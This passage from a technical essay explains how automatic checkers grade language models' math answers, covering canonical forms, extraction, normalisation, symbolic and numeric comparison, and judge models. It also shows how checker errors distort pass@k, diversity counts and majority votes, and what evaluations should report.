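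### Choosing a canonical form

A *canonical form* is one standard way of writing an expression. Once a program has converted every expression to this form, it can safely compare them character by character. To convert 24 + 54/3 + 21, for example, it reads the text as a sum of three terms, one of which is a quotient, then sorts the terms by a fixed rule and writes 21 + 24 + 54/3. Expressions 4 to 7 all become this string.

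The rules used by ModeBench and by Zhou and Li ignore order in sums and products, so they give three solutions here. The 4nums letter rule gives two.

Rules that help a solver find solutions quickly may make it miscount them. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) describes a fast solver for the television game on which these puzzles are based. To avoid wasted work, the solver never multiplies or divides by 1, never subtracts two equal numbers, and drops any subtraction or division that returns one of its own inputs, such as 8 − 4 = 4. It also combines each pair of numbers only with the larger first. These shortcuts make sense in the television game because contestants don't have to use every number. The Game of 24 requires every number, so the ban on multiplying by 1 would delete 1×2×3×4, one of the three solutions for 1, 2, 3 and 4. For the 63 puzzle, the larger-first rule would eliminate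 expression 3, but the solver could still add 18, 24 and 21 in three ways, depending on which pair it added first.

The letter rule can miscount solutions when a number repeats. For example, 3, 8, 5 and 5 make 24 as 3×8 + 5 − 5 and as 3×8×5÷5. If the two 5s have different letters, swapping them turns ab + c − d into ab + d − c, so the rule counts two formulas for the same written equation. If the 5s share a letter, both solutions reduce to ab, so the rule counts them as one even though the first adds and subtracts 5 and the second multiplies and divides by 5. A better rule keeps separate letters but treats two formulas as the same if they match after swapping letters that stand for equal numbers.

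Grouping solutions into classes also makes experiments easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave models the same four numbers in ascending and in descending order and compared their solutions. The order made almost no difference to the classes they chose. Comparing raw strings could have shown a large change if the models had just copied the numbers in the order they saw them.

### Grading an answer step by step

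Reference answers can be intervals, matrices or formulas with variables, as well as arithmetic expressions. A thorough checker works in stages, and it can reject a correct answer at any of them.

The checker must first find the answer in the model's text, a step called *extraction*. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company's public ranking of open models used to do this. Models had to end with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is", and the old program looked for that sentence. It found no answer when one model ended a solution by giving the perimeter of a triangle as 14 + 7√2 inches. It also missed another model's answer, which was in a box, a common convention in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for mathematics.

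The next stage is *normalisation*, which removes differences that don't affect the meaning and turns the text into a mathematical object. The LaTeX codes `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` both print one half, in different sizes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested two settings of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source checker. One setting rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{2}`. Both rejected `\frac{1}{2}` with a full stop after it.

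Normalisation can also go too far. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 3.14 and 3,14 as a wrongly rejected pair, since they differ only in regional convention. A checker that always read a comma as a decimal point would accept this pair, but it would also turn the list 1,3 into the number 1.3. Parsing can lose information too. When a model answered 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, the old leaderboard program kept only the 0.

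If both answers are numbers, the checker can compare their values. A strict comparison rejects 0.333333 when the reference is 1/3, so checkers usually allow a small tolerance. A relative tolerance of 0.01% accepts 85.71 for 600/7. It rejects 1.3% for 1.27%, another pair on Xu and colleagues' list, and whether that is right depends on how precise an answer the question asked for. A relative tolerance is also too loose for large whole numbers. Xin found that a checker with this tolerance accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference reached 10,000. It made no such errors below 10,000, so AIME answers, which go no higher than 999, would be safe.

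For formulas, the usual test is the *symbolic difference*. The checker subtracts one expression from the other and asks an algebra program, often the Python library SymPy, to simplify the result. If it simplifies to zero, the expressions are equal. This handles (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3, which a string comparison would separate. It should also handle a harder pair from *TinyV*:

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 2-\log 3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3-\ln 2}$$

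Both expressions equal about −1.71. Moving the minus sign into the denominator turns the second into the first, and the base of the logarithm cancels.

Subtracting one expression from the other to check that they are equal works only if the program can interpret both. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four items from n. The two are equal for every n, but the checker has to interpret the notation to confirm it. It also rejected 45° when the reference was π/4, which is the same angle, although 45 without the degree sign is a different number from π/4.

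*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from university-level problems. SymPy-based checking rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni with an upright i. It also rejected a generating function whose counting index was m instead of n, although the name of an index never matters. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute a third rejection, of a formula for a probability density, to the order of its terms. SymPy normally sorts terms automatically, so the surrounding conditions, such as "for u > 0", are a likelier cause.

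The last stage is to send rejected answers to a judge model. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) did this for 3,990 answers to research-level problems. The symbolic-difference test accepted 39.2% of them. Three judge models then voted on the rest and accepted 747 of those (30.8%). The judges were unanimous in 97.2% of cases. Snopov and Magai also checked 30% of the rejected answers by hand.

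Without the judges, the average score would have been 39% instead of 58%. The loss would also have varied by model, because between 23% and 44% of a model's accepted answers depended on the judges. Snopov and Magai therefore warn against reading much into small differences between models.

Judges make errors, such as wrongly accepting answers, which an earlier section covered. Their verdicts can also be inconsistent, which makes distinct answers hard to count. Aggarwal and colleagues had a judge compare eight answers in pairs. In some cases it matched one answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third, so the answers could not be sorted consistently into classes. They therefore checked each verdict against the other six answers, overturned it if it fitted them badly, and merged the answers that still matched.

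Numerical tolerance has the same flaw. With a tolerance of 0.01%, 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 doesn't match 10,002. Comparing canonical forms avoids this, because if two expressions have the same form as a third, they have the same form as each other.

### Why no checker can decide every case

For some kinds of expression, such as Countdown formulas written with letters instead of numbers, a program can always determine whether two are equal. It multiplies out the fractions, expands the brackets and checks whether the same terms remain on both sides.

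No method can decide, for every pair of expressions, whether the two are equivalent. In 1968, the mathematician Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from a variable x, rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression of this kind, whether it equals zero for all x.

The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This lets us construct an expression A that is negative somewhere only if a given equation has a solution in whole numbers. The expression |A| − A is zero for all x exactly when A is never negative. A program that could always recognise zero could therefore decide whether any such equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can do for every equation.

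The theorem means that a symbolic checker will sometimes fail to simplify a difference that is zero, however good its rules are. Most of the failures above are avoidable, though, including the one caused by a full stop after one half.

When simplification fails, the checker can substitute the same random numbers for the variables in both expressions and compare the results. One clear difference proves that the expressions are not equal. Agreement doesn't prove that they are equal, but it can be very strong evidence. If two different polynomials have degree 10 or less and the checker picks a value at random from a million whole numbers, the probability that they agree at that value is at most 1 in 100,000. The probability that they agree in two independent tests is at most 1 in 10 billion.

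This guarantee doesn't extend to every function. √(x²) and x are equal for every positive x but differ for every negative x, so a checker that tries only positive values will never tell them apart. When expressions have no variables, the checker has no values to randomise and can only calculate more digits. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to 12 decimal places, but the two aren't equal.

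A sensible order is to check the symbolic difference first, then compare the formulas at random values, and send only the remaining cases to a judge. Testing random values can quickly rule out most wrong formulas, so the judge has fewer chances to accept one.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's old grading program with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 submitted models. The test contained 1,324 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, models received credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, and the top 20 changed almost completely. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled because the old program couldn't read their boxed answers. On the algebra subsets, where answers are often sets or matrices, a few models gained nearly 90 points.

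The old score partly measured whether a model copied a particular sentence. Doing so is a real skill, but readers of a mathematics ranking would not expect it to determine the order.

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of three rule-based checkers on answers from a distilled DeepSeek model. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts and agreed closely with human graders on a sample. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets. *Recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, was lower:

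| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. It was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems that only those models solve, whose answers tend to be more complicated. Rule-based grading can therefore make the gap between a strong model and a weak one look smaller than it is. Sending rejected answers to a small judge model raised recall by about three points.

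Xu and colleagues report a much higher figure in *TinyV*. They examined 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found only one mistake. The paper's abstract presents the 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones, which can be much larger. Suppose a model gives 800 correct answers out of 1,000, and the checker rejects 10% of the correct answers and all 200 wrong ones. The 80 mistaken rejections are then 8% of all responses but 29% of the rejected ones.

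In September 2026, Xin published an audit of answer checkers that needs no judge. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal, so any rejection of a rewritten answer must be an error. The table shows how often each checker accepted the rewritten answers, counting only the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle.

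| Checker | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String cleaner from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% |
| Text, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

The string cleaner has the best score. Most of the rewritten answers differed from the originals only in spacing, punctuation or markup, which the cleaner strips out before comparing the text. It rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but its score excludes these because they are outside its stated scope. With them included, its score would be about 87%. The second checker was right whenever it returned a result, and all of its failures were crashes or unreadable input.

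Math-Verify's LaTeX and plain-expression settings disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 equivalent pairs. About 8,300 of these pairs involve forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to read, so part of the disagreement comes from using the wrong setting. Even if the settings disagreed on all of those, they also disagreed on at least 32% of the remaining pairs. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX setting's failures.

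These percentages are not error rates for real evaluations, as Xin acknowledges, because models don't produce the rewritten forms equally often. This is probably why Math-Verify did much better on the real answers that Huang and colleagues collected. The audit still shows that "graded with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description of a method.

Rule-based checkers and model judges differ more on more elaborate answers. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed and two people agreed on the right verdict. The people sided with o3 in 94% of them. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it is weak evidence of either checker's overall error rate, but it is good evidence for trusting o3 over Math-Verify when they disagree.

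### What the errors do to the scores

When a checker rejects correct answers, the effect on pass@k depends on whether the rejections are random or always fall on the same problems. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.5 on every problem. The table compares two checkers that each reject a tenth of the model's correct answers.

| | True score | Rejections at random | All correct answers rejected on a tenth of the problems |
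|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| Pass@100 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.90 |

A checker that rejects correct answers at random does little harm at large k, because it soon accepts another correct sample. On hard problems, a model needs about 11% more samples to reach the score it should have had, or roughly 111 instead of 100. But if the model always writes its answer to a problem in a form that the checker rejects, its measured success rate on that problem is zero however many samples it generates.

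In practice, a checker's rejections tend to cluster by problem. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on eight samples of the same problem, where 0 would mean that the errors are independent and 1 that they always occur together. They add that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

Early in the training runs of Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier's wrong rejections lowered pass@8 from 65% to 50%. With eight samples per problem, it found no correct answer on 50% of the problems, while the language models used as judges found none on 35%. If Prime Verifier rejected correct answers independently of one another, it would have to reject about a third of them to cause this drop, even if every problem had the success rate at which pass@8 is most sensitive to such rejections. Either it was that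 unreliable on these problems or its errors were concentrated on some of them.

Pass@k at large k can also measure variety of notation. For example, two models might both solve a problem half the time. One always writes the answer in a form that the checker rejects, so its measured pass@k is 0 for every k. The other uses an accepted form in 5% of its correct answers, so its measured success rate is 0.025, but its pass@8 is 0.18 and its pass@256 is 0.998. At k = 256 the second model appears far more capable, although the two differ only in how consistently they write their answers.

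String comparison could also distort comparisons between a base model and its RLVR-trained version. Learning the required format can raise the trained model's score, but training could also lead the model to consistently write answers in a form that the checker rejects. The model would then be marked wrong on the problem even at large k, which could create a false crossing. Yang checked the problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL had lost and found no sign of this.

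Grading errors can also reduce measured diversity. If a model always writes one of its two solutions in a form the grader rejects, that solution never counts toward distinct@K, however often the model finds it. A study that grades and counts by string matching can therefore miss some correct solutions and count others more than once, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

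Both kinds of error affect majority voting. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2, and of ten samples, three give 1/2, three give 0.5, and four give 2. A vote over strings returns 2, although six samples are correct.

### What to report

Xin recommends stating which checker an evaluation used, its version, its extraction settings and the software it ran on. The report should also include the share of answers on which the checker reached no verdict, since crashes and rejections need different fixes. The same settings should apply to every model in a comparison. If a judge model decided some answers, reporting scores with and without it shows how much the results depend on the judge.

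Evaluators can test a checker before using it by rewriting each reference answer in several equivalent forms and confirming that the checker accepts them. Xin's audit, with more than 307,000 verdicts, ran on five machines without GPUs.

For pass@k at large k, the rejected answers most worth rereading are those on problems where the checker accepted no answer. When k equals the number of samples drawn, every other problem already counts as solved, so a wrongly rejected answer there can't change the score. A person or a strong judge can often reread these rejected answers quickly, because a model that repeats itself gives only a few different final answers to each problem.

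A paper that reports a diversity count needs to state its rule for when two equations count as the same solution, in enough detail for someone else to apply it. The rule needs to cover reordered sums, negative intermediate results, multiplication by 1 and repeated numbers. A worked puzzle, like the seven expressions for 63, makes the rule much easier to understand. Reporting the raw string count beside the count of solution classes shows how much of the apparent variety comes from writing the same solution in different ways. Publishing the samples lets other researchers apply a different rule without running the model again.
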